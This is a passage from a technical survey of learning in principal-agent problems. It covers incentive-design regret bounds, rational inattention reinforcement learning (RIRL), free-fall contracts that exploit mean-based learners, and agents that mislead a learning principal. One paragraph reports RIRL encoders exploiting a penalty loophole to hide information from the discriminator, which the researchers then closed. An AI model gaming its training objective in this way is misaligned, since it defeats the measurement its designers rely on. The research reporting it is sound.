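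Repeating one charge would reveal only one point on that line, so the principal alternates between random charges, which provide information, and the charge that currently looks best. It ignores responses at the limits of what an agent can choose, where the marginal benefit need not equal the charge. Vasileiou and colleagues measure regret as the sum of squared distances between the agents' choices and the desired ones. They prove that this sum grows more slowly than the number of rounds t, at best roughly as t^(2/3) log t.

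*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* extends the method to agents that affect one another's costs. In this version, regret based on the squared error in social cost grows roughly as √t log t, and the error in estimated preferences shrinks as 1/√t. The method can also handle random disturbances to agents' costs by repeating the same incentive several times.

Both papers depend on how the agents respond. The earlier one assumes an immediate best response, which Vasileiou and colleagues call "standard (idealized)", and the later one assumes that the agents reach an equilibrium. Neither has the sudden drop in profit seen in the effort example, because a perfectly rational household changes its consumption only slightly when the charge changes slightly. The drop comes from combining perfect rationality with a choice between discrete actions.

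For agents with separate actions, some noise can even help the principal learn. A perfect best responder reveals only which action it prefers, so the principal has to search for the payment at which it switches. A quantal agent also reveals how strong its preference is. In the effort example, the log of the odds of working is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta(0.8x - c),$$

where c is the cost of effort. Suppose the principal sees that the agent works 69% of the time at a payment of 1.1, which gives log-odds of about 0.8. The agent could have a precision of 10 and a cost of 0.8, or a precision of 5 and a cost of 0.72. At a payment of 1.2, the first agent would work about 83% of the time and the second about 77%, so a second payment shows which it is.

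Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that this variation can be necessary. In their setting, a leader tries to learn the reward function of a follower that plays a quantal response. In one example, a ranger patrol has to predict what poachers will do. If the patrol always follows the same plan, it learns how poachers respond to that plan, but two different reward functions may explain this behaviour and predict different responses to a new plan. In some games, no amount of data from a single plan can guarantee that the leader makes a good choice.

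Their algorithm chooses informative plans and estimates the reward function that makes the observed responses most likely. After K interactions, the leader's loss from using the estimate is at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features that determine the follower's reward. No algorithm can improve on the 1/√K rate in the hardest games. The leader has to know which features matter, and the follower's choices have to fit the quantal formula. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses the same kind of follower, whose behavior ranges from ignoring the leader completely to best-responding, depending on a coefficient.

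Other recent work still assumes that agents choose their exact best response. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026), a new follower arrives each round with one of several sets of preferences, and the leader knows neither the preferences nor how common each set is. The leader may see only the follower's action. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) also assumes that followers respond to the current offer without considering future rounds. The paper justifies this assumption for online platforms and security games, where followers pursue immediate gains. The assumption is harder to justify when the same agent returns every day, because the agent may refuse a good offer to influence later ones. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* cites earlier work on agents that mislead a learning principal in this way.

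### Whether the assumption is worth keeping

One reason to assume that agents best-respond exactly is that contracts are then easy to calculate, with one linear program for each action. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that calculating a single-decision contract remains manageable without this assumption. Their algorithm considers every pair of actions, one as the agent's best response and the other as its worst near-best response, and solves n + 1 linear programs for each pair when there are n actions. Ten actions therefore require about 1,100 programs instead of 10, which a computer can still solve easily. The tractability argument is stronger outside contracts, because in general Stackelberg games even approximating the leader's best commitment against near-best responses is NP-hard.

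The assumption also provides a clear benchmark, though not an upper limit on the principal's profit. In the effort example, a best-responding agent produces the highest possible combined gain, 0.6, but the principal earned a higher profit, 0.78, from an agent that chose at random. A principal that beats the rational benchmark may be benefiting from its agents' mistakes.

The most practical defence of this assumption is that learning agents approach a best response as they train. Results with M3RL's trained workers and with new agents in the larger Coin Game support this, but results in the smaller Coin Game, where the principal had to increase its payments, do not. The defence is weaker for people. Mu and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which human principals and agents behaved very differently from what theory predicts.

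Even for programs, the contracts that are optimal under full rationality are especially hard to learn from. At a payment of 1.01 in the effort example, working is better than shirking by only 0.008 per attempt, while the payment on each attempt is either 0 or 1.01. An agent that knew only its average results would have to try each action about 11,500 times before this difference was twice its standard error. At a payment of 1.1, about 140 tries of each would be enough. With a fully rational agent, the larger payment reduces the principal's profit from 0.49 to 0.41, but it gives a learning agent a realistic chance of discovering that working is better than shirking.

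## Principals with limited attention

All the principals described so far can observe and use information without effort, but a human manager needs time and effort to check each employee's work. In rational inattention, a model that the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, a decision-maker weighs the effort of learning more against the value of better decisions. A manager keeps learning about her employees only while the better decisions are worth the effort. She may knowingly accept some mistakes because avoiding them would take too much work.

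Mu and colleagues build this model into a method called Rational Inattention Reinforcement Learning (RIRL). RIRL subtracts a penalty from the principal's reward for the information it uses, then trains the principal in the usual way. The principal may then ignore useful information because the penalty for using it would exceed the reward it brings in.

### Measuring attention in bits

RIRL bases the charge on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an observation o and an action a, it is

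$$I(a;o) = \sum_{a,o} p(a,o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,o)}{p(a)\,p(o)}.$$

Here p(a, o) is how often action a and observation o occur together, and p(a)p(o) is how often they would if they were independent.

Suppose a worker succeeds half the time, and a manager pays 1 for a success and nothing for a failure. Her payment reveals the outcome exactly, so the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. If she pays the same amount whatever happens, it is 0. If she looks only briefly and misreads one outcome in ten, it is about 0.53 bits. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, the initial uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that remains, which in the last example is 1 − 0.47.

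The principal maximises its expected utility minus λI(a; o), where λ is the penalty per bit of mutual information between its actions a and its observations o. When λ = 0, the principal has no attention limit. As λ rises, its actions depend less on what it observes.

### How RIRL estimates the charge

In a large problem, nobody can write down the probabilities in the formula, so RIRL estimates their ratio with a second network, the discriminator. The system records pairs of observations and actions during training, then shuffles the actions to create pairs in which the two are unrelated. The discriminator learns to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. If it assigns probability d to a pair being real, then d/(1 − d) estimates the ratio p(a, o)/(p(a)p(o)).

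For the manager who misreads one outcome in ten, "success, paid" makes up 45% of real pairs and 25% of shuffled ones. A perfect discriminator would therefore give this pair a probability of 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64, of being real. The ratio of the two frequencies is 1.8, and its logarithm is 0.85 bits. For "success, not paid", the ratio is 0.2 and the logarithm is −2.32 bits. RIRL thus lowers the manager's reward for each correct decision and raises it for each mistake, with an average penalty of 0.53 bits. The ratio changes whenever the principal's policy changes, so Mu and colleagues let the discriminator learn five to ten times faster than the principal.

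Some information is also harder to get than other information. A used car's price is easy to see, for example, but its condition is not. RIRL divides the principal's observations into channels and gives each its own price. For each channel m, a network called an encoder passes on a distorted copy of the observation,

$$y^m = o^m + \mu^m + \sigma^m\varepsilon,$$

where ε is random noise. The encoder learns the shift $\mu^m$ and the amount of noise $\sigma^m$. More noise means less information and a lower charge. The principal chooses its action from these copies and never sees the originals. Training has to start with very little noise, because Mu and colleagues found that the principal learned nothing if the copies were uninformative at the beginning.

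A recurrent network stores the information the principal has already acquired, so the principal can use an early observation in later steps without being penalized for it again. When the discriminator could not see this memory, the encoders learned codes that revealed almost nothing by themselves but that the principal could decode with its memory, so it got the information with almost no penalty. Mu and colleagues closed this loophole by giving the memory to the discriminator too.

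### One worker and one payment

The first experiment has one worker, who chooses a level of effort. Output matches that level with probability 0.7, and other outputs are less likely the further they are from it. The principal's profit is the output minus the payment. The principal chooses an average payment for each output level and how much payments vary around that average. This variation represents the principal's uncertainty about what the worker produced.

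The worker is risk-averse. Its utility is 1 − 1/w for a payment w, minus its effort, so raising the payment from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only about 0.17. The worker knows the payment schedule in advance and chooses its effort by quantal response.

Mirrlees's theoretical schedule for this kind of problem is

$$W(z) = \max(Az + B,\; C)^{1/\rho},$$

where z is output, ρ measures risk aversion, and A, B and C are constants. With ρ = 2, as here, pay is flat at low outputs and then rises like a square root. RIRL's schedules fit this formula with an r² of 0.99. The fitted value of ρ was near the true value for some workers, such as 2.19 at a precision of 5, and tended to rise with precision.

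The fit confirms that RIRL finds schedules of a sensible shape, but it is a weak test because Mu and colleagues estimated A, B and ρ from the same schedules, which gives the formula a lot of freedom to match any smooth curve of this kind. The treatment of attention also differs, since Mirrlees's principal spends money to reduce the noise in its reading of output.

As λ rose, the learned schedules became flatter and profit fell towards what the principal would earn by paying nothing. But up to a point, the worker could benefit from the principal's inattention. The effort example from the beginning suggests why. Suppose the principal misreads one outcome in ten. A worker who works now gets paid 82% of the time instead of 90%, and one who shirks gets paid 18% of the time instead of 10%. Working makes less difference to the worker's pay, so the principal has to offer a larger payment.

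| | Reads every outcome correctly | Misreads one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed for work | 1 | 1.25 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Profit before attention charge | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Profit after a charge of 0.6 per bit | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Worker's expected gain | 0.10 | 0.225 |

When attention is this difficult, the principal does better to be careless, and the worker's gain more than doubles. As attention becomes harder still, the worker eventually loses this benefit because the principal stops rewarding output altogether. In Mu and colleagues' experiment, the range in which inattention helped the worker tended to be wider for more precise workers. These workers respond more reliably to a good schedule, so the principal has more reason to keep attending to them.

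The worker's risk aversion matters more here than in the earlier contracts. If the worker cared only about average pay, the principal could avoid almost the entire attention charge by paying 100 for one success in every hundred, picked at random, and never looking at the other outcomes. The worker would expect the same amount per success, but the mutual information would fall from 0.47 bits to about 0.001. A risk-averse worker would demand much higher average pay to accept such a lottery.

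### Why entropy gives a misleading answer

Many reinforcement learning programs already include entropy regularisation, a term that looks similar to mutual information. It rewards a program for acting unpredictably, which helps it explore, and researchers also use it to model imperfect decisions. Mu and colleagues tested it in place of mutual information and got very different schedules.

Entropy regularisation encourages random payments even when they save no attention. A manager who always pays nothing uses no attention, so her mutual information is zero and RIRL applies no penalty. Entropy regularisation gives her no bonus, however, because her behaviour is completely predictable. A manager who tosses a coin to decide whether to pay also ignores the outcome, yet she gets the largest possible bonus.

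In the experiment, a stronger entropy term made payments vary enormously. The principal compensated with a steeper average schedule, and profit fell below what it would have earned by paying nothing. Limited attention could not explain this result, because paying nothing requires no attention.

The formula for a one-step decision makes the difference clearer. If the payoffs u(a, o) are fixed, the best policy under a mutual-information charge is

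$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{u(a,o)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,e^{u(a',o)/\lambda}},$$

a result from the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay. This is a quantal response with precision 1/λ, except that each action has a weight p(a), its overall frequency. When attention is expensive, the decision-maker falls back on its usual action. Under entropy regularisation all the weights are equal, so it falls back on choosing at random.

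### Four workers with hidden abilities

In the second experiment, the principal manages four workers over several steps. Each worker randomly gets one of five ability levels at the start of an episode, and the principal cannot see it. At each step, the principal sets an hourly wage for each worker. The worker then chooses its hours h and its effort e, and produces

$$z = h(\nu + e),$$

where ν is its ability. It earns the wage times its hours, while the discomfort of working is proportional to $h^{\alpha}(1 + e)$. Effort makes each hour more productive and more unpleasant but adds nothing to the worker's pay at that step.

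The principal receives information through three channels. The first covers the time, the hours worked and the team's total output, and carries no penalty. The second covers each worker's output and the third covers each worker's effort, with separate penalties for using them. The workers face no penalty for information. The main results come from five-step episodes and are averaged over 20 runs, each with about 31 million training episodes.

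| | Output costly to observe | Effort costly to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's profit | Falls | Rises |
| Workers' average utility | Rises | Falls |
| Workers' effort | Generally falls | Rises at every ability level |

When individual output is expensive to observe, the principal is less certain which workers are able. It can no longer match each wage closely to ability, so it raises the average wage to ensure that workers still produce enough. Mu and colleagues call this a "better safe than sorry" approach. The wage gap between the most and least able workers was much narrower at a price of 6 per bit than when output was free to observe. The least able workers gained, the most able lost, and utility became more equal. Some workers put in longer hours, but effort fell, so output stayed the same or fell at every ability level even though the principal paid more.

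Making effort harder to observe has nearly the opposite effect, because it gives workers a reason to exaggerate their abilities. The most profitable wage is higher for a more able worker, since a higher wage makes that worker put in more hours. The principal can estimate ability from output per hour, which is ability plus effort (ν + e). A worker with an ability of 1 who adds 0.5 of effort produces 1.5 per hour, the same as a worker with an ability of 1.5 who adds no effort. A principal that doesn't see effort can't subtract it to tell the two workers apart, so it may pay both the higher wage.

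Less able workers therefore gain by working harder early on, in the hope of a better wage later. More able workers then have to work harder too, to distinguish themselves. Economists use the term "signalling", following Michael Spence's 1973 work on education and hiring, for burdensome behaviour meant to reveal a hidden quality. If everyone makes the effort, wages may end up much as they were before, and the principal gets the extra output almost free. The workers are left with more unpleasant hours, an outcome Mu and colleagues compare to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

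The mechanism depends on the principal continuing to observe individual output. When the penalties for observing output and effort were both high, the penalty for observing effort stopped mattering, because a worker gains nothing by raising output that the principal ignores. Measurements of how much the principal learned fit this explanation. Raising the penalty for observing effort hardly changed how much the principal learned about output, whereas raising the penalty for observing output also reduced what it learned about effort.

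The principal earns more when information becomes expensive because workers then expect it not to look at their effort. A principal with free information could promise to ignore effort, but it would have no reason to keep that promise when setting wages, whereas the cost of information makes the promise believable. This resembles the difference between the two equilibria in the two-stage project, where the principal also gained from a commitment it would later want to break.

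The principal also learned when to pay attention. With a penalty of 3 per bit of information about output, it used the most information at the start of an episode, and this initial peak was higher in longer episodes. Abilities stay the same throughout an episode, so the earlier the principal learns about them, the more wage decisions it can improve.

How far these results generalise depends on how Mu and colleagues built the economy. They chose utility functions that make a higher wage profitable for a more able worker. Without that link, workers would gain nothing by exaggerating their ability. In the first experiment, they calculate the worker's response to every schedule directly. In the second, the principal and workers learn at the same time and at the same rate, so, as with the AI Economist, training is not guaranteed to end in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

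### Evidence from people

RIRL is meant to make artificial managers behave more like human ones, and Mu and colleagues cite laboratory tests of rational inattention to support it. In the main test, reported in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed people a screen of red and blue balls. The reward for each choice depended on how many were red. They set no time limit, so anyone willing to count could always choose correctly.

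Some evidence supports the rational inattention model. In one experiment, adding an option made people more likely to choose an existing one. Under ordinary quantal response, a new option can only reduce the probability of choosing the others. Rational inattention can explain the increase because a new option may make it worthwhile to look more closely, and people who do may find that an existing option is best. In another experiment, the behavior of 81% of participants was consistent with some cost of attention.

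The mutual-information cost that RIRL uses did less well. Suppose two states are equally likely and a person identifies the right one 70% of the time. With this cost, the model predicts that doubling the reward for a correct answer will raise accuracy to 84%, and quadrupling it will raise accuracy to 97%. Dean and Neligh's participants usually responded less strongly than that. They also found it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, although mutual information does not depend on how similar two states look. Dean and Neligh's published 2023 version also concludes that people's behaviour does not fit these costs.

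*Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) measures the gap with a broader family of costs, in which a single number, α, controls how strongly accuracy responds to rewards. Mutual information corresponds to α = −1, and higher values mean a weaker response. The estimate from Dean and Neligh's data is around 3. If managers resemble these participants, RIRL probably exaggerates how much more carefully they will monitor workers when the stakes rise.

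The habit term p(a) has better support. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) found that people favour actions they take often, even when this means ignoring some information about the current situation. People did this more when they had more to remember. A manager who behaved this way would drift towards paying her usual wage, a pattern similar to RIRL's flatter schedules.

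None of these experiments asked people to set wages for others, so they test RIRL's assumption about attention but not its predictions about managers. Signalling also requires workers to work out what their manager is overlooking. Mu and colleagues point out that rational inattention leaves out other human tendencies, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards or disliking losses more than one likes equal gains. They advise against using the simulations for real decisions.

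### Alternatives and later models

Later work has mostly changed how models penalize attention. *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Evans and Ganesh, 2024) penalizes agents for departing from a prior belief about what to do. This penalty is easier to calculate than mutual information because it uses a given prior instead of an estimate of how often the agent takes each action overall. But the penalty can be infinite if the agent takes an action that its prior rules out.

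*Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (Evans, Ardon and Ganesh, 2025) proposes a penalty that depends on the size of the change. For a manager who always pays 20, the penalty would be 1 for switching to 21 and 20 for switching to 40. To motivate this, the paper analyses an experiment in which groups of four people chose how many of their 40 tokens to contribute to a common fund. Each token contributed returned only 0.4 to its owner, so a selfish player would give nothing. Over 20 rounds, contributions drifted down, but most players changed their expected contribution by fewer than 5 tokens at a time. The penalty would produce this kind of stickiness, although Evans and colleagues had not yet trained agents with it.

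*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) keeps mutual information but avoids the discriminator. Its program has only four actions, so it can keep a running average of how often it takes each one. Wu and Sims also use the information penalty to predict how long a decision takes, with unusual actions taking longer. That would give researchers a second way to test the model on people, but so far Wu and Sims have only simulated it.

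Wu and Sims trained single agents to cross grids with hazards that changed every 100 episodes. Agents with a higher information penalty lost less performance immediately after each change but earned lower returns in the end. A principal whose workforce changes could face the same trade-off. A simple wage rule may lose less profit when new workers arrive than one fitted closely to the old workers, but it may also earn less once the team is stable.

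When the agents' own attention is limited, a principal may also be able to influence them by directing it. *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026) models a principal that draws an agent's attention to particular features of its options, without changing the agent's values or beliefs. A navigation app could do this by showing the scenery along a route more prominently than the travel time. A principal could not influence RIRL's workers this way, because they see everything they need without any limit on their attention.

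## When principal and agent exploit each other's learning

An agent that learns from past rewards takes time to respond when its pay changes, and a principal that knows the agent's learning rule can profit from the delay. Similarly, an agent that knows how its principal learns can act to raise its own future pay. Theorists have studied both cases, mostly with learners much simpler than neural networks.

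### Three kinds of learner

The followers in Brero and colleagues' work were no-regret learners, which in the long run do as well on average as the best single action in hindsight. Their learning rule, like some of the most common no-regret algorithms, is also mean-based. A mean-based learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far and rarely picks an action whose total is well below the best one. Formally, over T rounds, if an action's total is more than γT below the best, the learner picks that action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows.

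A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter standard. For each action it has used, it could not have gained much by replacing every use of that action with any one other action.

Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, repeat the hidden-effort problem from economics many times and let the principal change the contract at any time. If the principal never changes it, any no-regret agent eventually best-responds to it almost all the time, so the principal earns what it would from a rational agent. They ask how much more the principal can earn by changing the contract.

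### Two actions leave nothing to exploit

In the effort example from the beginning, the best fixed contract pays 1 per success and earns the principal 0.5 a round. A mean-based agent works as long as the average payment offered so far is at least 1, even if the current payment is lower.

Suppose the principal offers 1.25 for the first 80% of the rounds and nothing afterwards. The average falls to 1 only at the very end, so the agent works throughout. The principal earns 0.9 × (14/9 − 1.25) = 0.275 in each paid round and 1.4 in each unpaid one. Its average profit is

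$$0.8 \times 0.275 + 0.2 \times 1.4 = 0.5,$$

exactly what the fixed contract earns. The free work at the end only makes up for the overpayment at the beginning. If the principal stopped paying sooner, the agent would start shirking before the end, and each round of shirking brings in only 0.156. Guruganesh and colleagues note that no changing contract can beat the best fixed one against a no-regret agent with only two actions.

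### How a third action changes the result

Their main example has three levels of effort, and a success is worth 1 to the principal.

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

The principal uses a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the reward. A share of 1/3 just covers the cost of medium effort, and a share of 2/3 makes high effort as good for the agent as medium. Either contract earns the principal 1/3 a round, and no fixed contract earns more.

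Now suppose the relationship lasts 1,200 rounds. The principal pays a share just above 2/3 for 600 rounds and then nothing. For each level of effort, the table shows roughly what the agent would have earned in total by choosing that level in every round.

| Effort | After 600 rounds | After 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 100 | 0 |
| High | 100 | −200 |

The agent chooses high effort while the pay lasts. After the pay stops, each round takes 1/2 off the total for high effort but only 1/6 off the total for medium. High effort falls behind almost immediately, but medium effort stays ahead of doing nothing until round 1,200, so the agent makes a medium effort for 600 rounds without pay. The principal earns 200 in the first half and 300 in the second, 500 in all, compared with 400 from the best fixed contract. The agent gains 100 in the first half and loses it in the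 second.

The principal's extra profit comes from the agent's running total for medium effort. That total includes what medium effort would have earned in the paid rounds, even though the agent hardly ever made a medium effort then and the principal hardly ever paid for one. With two actions, an agent that stops working can only shirk, which is worth little to the principal.

This agent meets the no-regret standard because it ends with 0 and no single level of effort would have earned it more over the 1,200 rounds. But it would have saved 100 by making no effort in the rounds where it made a medium one. A no-swap-regret learner avoids this kind of loss, and a principal facing such a learner can do no better by changing the contract over time than by offering the best fixed contract.

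### Why the best contract drops straight to zero

Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that, in the long run, no other sequence of linear contracts guarantees the principal more against mean-based agents.

The agent's choice depends on the average share it has been offered so far. Suppose the principal lowers its payments gradually, so that the average falls through a range where the agent makes a medium effort. The principal could instead make those payments earlier, holding the average for a while at the threshold between high and medium effort, and then pay nothing. The average would reach the same value at the same time, but while it is at the threshold, a tiny extra payment is enough to get high effort. Repeating this change moves all the payments to the start. To find the best contract, a computer only has to compare pairs of thresholds, one where the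 average starts to fall and one where it stops.

With more than two outcomes, a free fall is still best if the principal can only scale a fixed contract up or down. If the principal can also change the relative payments for different outcomes, it can sometimes do better than a free fall. Guruganesh and colleagues used a computer search to find a problem with four actions and four outcomes where a free fall earns at most 0.753 a round and another sequence of contracts earns at least 0.764. They leave open whether any algorithm can always find the best sequence.

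### When the agent also gains

A free fall can leave the agent better off than the principal's best fixed contract would. Over the whole relationship, a mean-based agent earns on average what a best-responding agent would earn under the average contract. If the principal starts generously and the relationship ends soon after the fall begins, the average share offered can be much higher than the share in that fixed contract.

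Suppose an agent can choose among four levels of effort, with costs of 0, 0.03, 0.21 and 0.51 and success probabilities of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The best fixed contract pays a share of 0.1, and the agent responds with the second level of effort. The principal earns 0.27 a round and the agent gains nothing. If the principal instead pays a share of 0.75 for 80% of the rounds and nothing after that, the agent makes the highest effort while it is paid and the third level afterwards. The principal's average profit rises to 0.32 and the agent's average gain to 0.15.

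Guruganesh and colleagues prove that both parties' relative gains can be arbitrarily large as the number of actions grows. A no-swap-regret agent would not get these gains, because the principal would have no reason to offer it more than the best fixed contract. So an agent can earn more by using an algorithm with a weaker guarantee. In auctions, by contrast, a seller can take the entire surplus from a mean-based buyer.

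### Uncertainty about the end

All of these plans require the principal to know when the relationship will end. In the 1,200-round example, if the relationship ended at round 600, the principal would have earned 200, no more than under a fixed contract. If it continued to round 2,400, the principal could go back to paying a share of 1/3 after round 1,200, but its lead over a fixed contract would stay at 100, falling from 25% to 12.5% of the fixed contract's profit. The principal would have to overpay the agent again before another free fall.

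Guruganesh and colleagues prove that no principal can keep a given percentage lead at every possible end date if the range of dates is wide enough. In this example, their bound means the principal cannot keep a 25% lead at every date once the latest possible date is more than about 7.4 times the earliest. A principal that could gain from a free fall with a known end date can still keep some lead over any limited range of end dates, though it may be tiny.

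The advantage is also much smaller in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a player's earnings can exceed the value of the game by at most its opponent's regret. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, show that a player who knows the game and the learner's update rule can gain an amount of the same order as that regret. A learner that updates slowly takes longer to drop bad actions, but one that updates quickly is easier for its opponent to keep switching back and forth. The best compromise limits the learner's total loss over T rounds to the order of √T, so its loss per round approaches zero. In the contract example, by contrast, the principal's extra profit is 1/12 per round however long the relationship lasts.

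### Learning what to pay an honest agent

How hard it is for a principal to learn depends first on what it can observe. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the principal sees the agent's action. In each round, the principal can offer a payment for one of K actions, and the agent picks the action worth most to it, including any payment. The agent knows its own value for each action, but the principal knows neither those values nor its own average reward from each action. The principal therefore faces a bandit problem in which it can only try an option by paying the agent to choose it.

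If the agent values its favourite action at 0.7 and another at 0.4, the principal has to pay just over 0.3 to get it to choose the other. In Scheid and colleagues' algorithm, the principal finds this amount by binary search, halving the range of possible payments after each of the agent's choices. If there are a million rounds in total, the search takes 20 rounds per action. The principal then adds a tiny amount to each payment to break ties and runs a standard bandit algorithm on its rewards minus the payments. With K actions and T rounds, its regret is at most of order √(KT log T), almost as low as in an ordinary bandit problem.

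Liu and Ratliff (2024), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, let the agent learn its own values too. The agent picks the action whose average past reward plus current payment is highest, so the payment it needs changes as its estimates change. Their algorithm still occasionally pays for actions it has judged poor, because this makes later searches for the right payment easier. Regret is again of order √(KT log T). If the agent also explores at random with a probability that falls over time, a single response can mislead the search. The algorithm then repeats its searches and tests, which raises the regret bound to about $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

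The previous bound for exploring agents grew roughly as $T^{11/12}$, even though it applied only to agents that chose their truly best action whenever they were not exploring. Ignoring constants, that bound allows an average loss of about 0.32 per round over a million rounds, compared with 0.01 for $T^{2/3}$.

When the principal sees only outcomes, learning a good contract gets harder as the number of possible outcomes grows. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, prove that with m outcomes and best-responding agents, the lowest achievable worst-case regret over T rounds grows roughly as $T^{m/(m+1)}$. Over a million rounds, this is about 10,000 with two outcomes and 100,000 with five. Poiani and Bernasconi (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, achieve regret of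 order √T in a simpler problem, where the agent has two actions and one fixed, unknown cost of effort. Their principal finds the cost by binary search and then adds a safety margin to the contract, much like Ivanov and colleagues' nudging.

### Agents that mislead the principal

Binary search works only if the agent answers honestly. Suppose an agent needs an incentive of 0.3 to choose an action and the principal first offers 0.5. An honest agent accepts, and the search ends near 0.3. A strategic agent refuses, so the principal concludes that the agent needs more than 0.5. If the agent accepts every later offer, the search ends just above 0.5. By refusing, the agent loses 0.2 once but gains about 0.2 in every round after the search.

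Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, reduce this temptation by making the principal respond slowly. If it ignores each response for D rounds, and the agent discounts later rewards by γ per round, the agent will give up at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

in the present to influence the future, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds brings this below 0.01. With γ = 0.99, it takes 917 rounds. The principal still needs a learning algorithm that tolerates small deviations from a best response. For pricing with unknown demand, Haghtalab and colleagues achieve regret of about √T + 1/(1 − γ), so patience on the agent's part adds a fixed loss instead of one that keeps growing.

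Delay does not help if the agent cares about all future rounds equally. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study this case by limiting how much the agent can manipulate. In their model, a leader and a follower choose contributions u and v towards a target ζ that only the follower knows. Their costs are

$$\text{leader: } (\zeta-u-v)^2 + 2u^2 + \beta v^2, \qquad \text{follower: } (\zeta-u-v)^2 + v^2.$$

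The leader announces how its contribution will depend on the follower's contribution and on its own estimate of the target. The leader sees the follower's contribution with random noise and uses this observation to improve its estimate.

Suppose β is 1.5 and the target is 1. If the leader's estimate is correct, the leader contributes about 0.23 and the follower about 0.31. If the leader instead believes the target is 3, it contributes the full 1 and the follower contributes nothing. The follower therefore has a reason to contribute more now than it would like, so that the leader overestimates the target and contributes more later.

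Güçlü and colleagues give the follower a budget $C_T$ for the expected sum of its squared deviations from an honest response, multiplied by a constant. The leader's lowest achievable worst-case regret is of order

$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T, T\}\}.$$

Without manipulation, regret grows only as log T. If the manipulation budget grows in proportion to T, regret does too, and the leader's average loss never disappears. The proof of the lower bound relies on imitation. If the leader could accurately distinguish two nearby targets, a follower with one target could gain by acting as if it had the other.

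A simple rule achieves this bound. The leader calculates the target that each past contribution would imply if the follower were honest, then averages the results. The leader does not need to know the follower's budget.

Manipulation can help a leader that uses a poor learning rule. In one example, the leader's estimate averages only 0.46 when the target is 1, so a follower that wants a higher estimate pushes it closer to the target. If the follower has a very small budget, the leader's average loss falls from 0.1461 to 0.1457, but with a larger budget the loss rises to 0.1546. The benefit is tiny, and the leader could do much better by correcting its own rule.

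Agents may also hide what they can do. In *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026), the agent chooses which of its possible actions to disclose, and the principal designs the most profitable contract without realising that the list is incomplete. According to *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, earlier work shows that without any assumption about how agents respond, no learning rule can prevent a principal's regret from growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

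### What carries over to deep reinforcement learning

A deep reinforcement learner need not be mean-based or no-regret, so these theorems do not determine how much a principal could gain from one. One difference is how the learners weight past rewards. The standard Q-learning update, which *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses for agents in a repeated game, moves an action's estimated value part of the way towards each new result. With a fixed learning rate, old rewards gradually lose their weight, whereas a mean-based learner's totals weight every round equally.

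Suppose a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 considers only the current round and faces the three-level free-fall contract. When the pay stops, its estimates for medium and high effort are both about 1/6. It then tries high effort about three times and medium effort about seven times before both estimates fall below zero. The principal gets about ten rounds of unpaid work instead of 600, and a longer paid period would not add more. With a learning rate of 0.001, this takes about a hundred times as long, so a slow learner is still vulnerable.

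What the agent can see matters as much as how it learns. A mean-based agent chooses by comparing actions' total past payoffs, which combine rounds with different contracts, so its choice hardly depends on the current offer. Liu and Ratliff's agent adds the current payment to its estimates, so it stops choosing a paid action as soon as the payment no longer makes that action the best. Ivanov and colleagues' agents also take the contract as an input. A network trained on a wide range of offers, including zero, could respond to a pay cut immediately, but one trained only on generous offers might not.

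Learners that the theorems don't cover can also be exploited. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) shows that players who know their opponents' Q-learning algorithm can exploit them in repeated games. These players treat the opponents' Q-values as the state of an environment and plan how to change them. The lever-puller in Yang and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness, since it kept pulling the lever after the reward no longer made up for the penalty, although nobody had designed the incentives to exploit this.

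The regret bounds for a learning principal transfer less easily because each assumes a particular model of the agent's responses, and a network in training may not fit any of these models. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) notes that Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge when all the agents in a game are learning.

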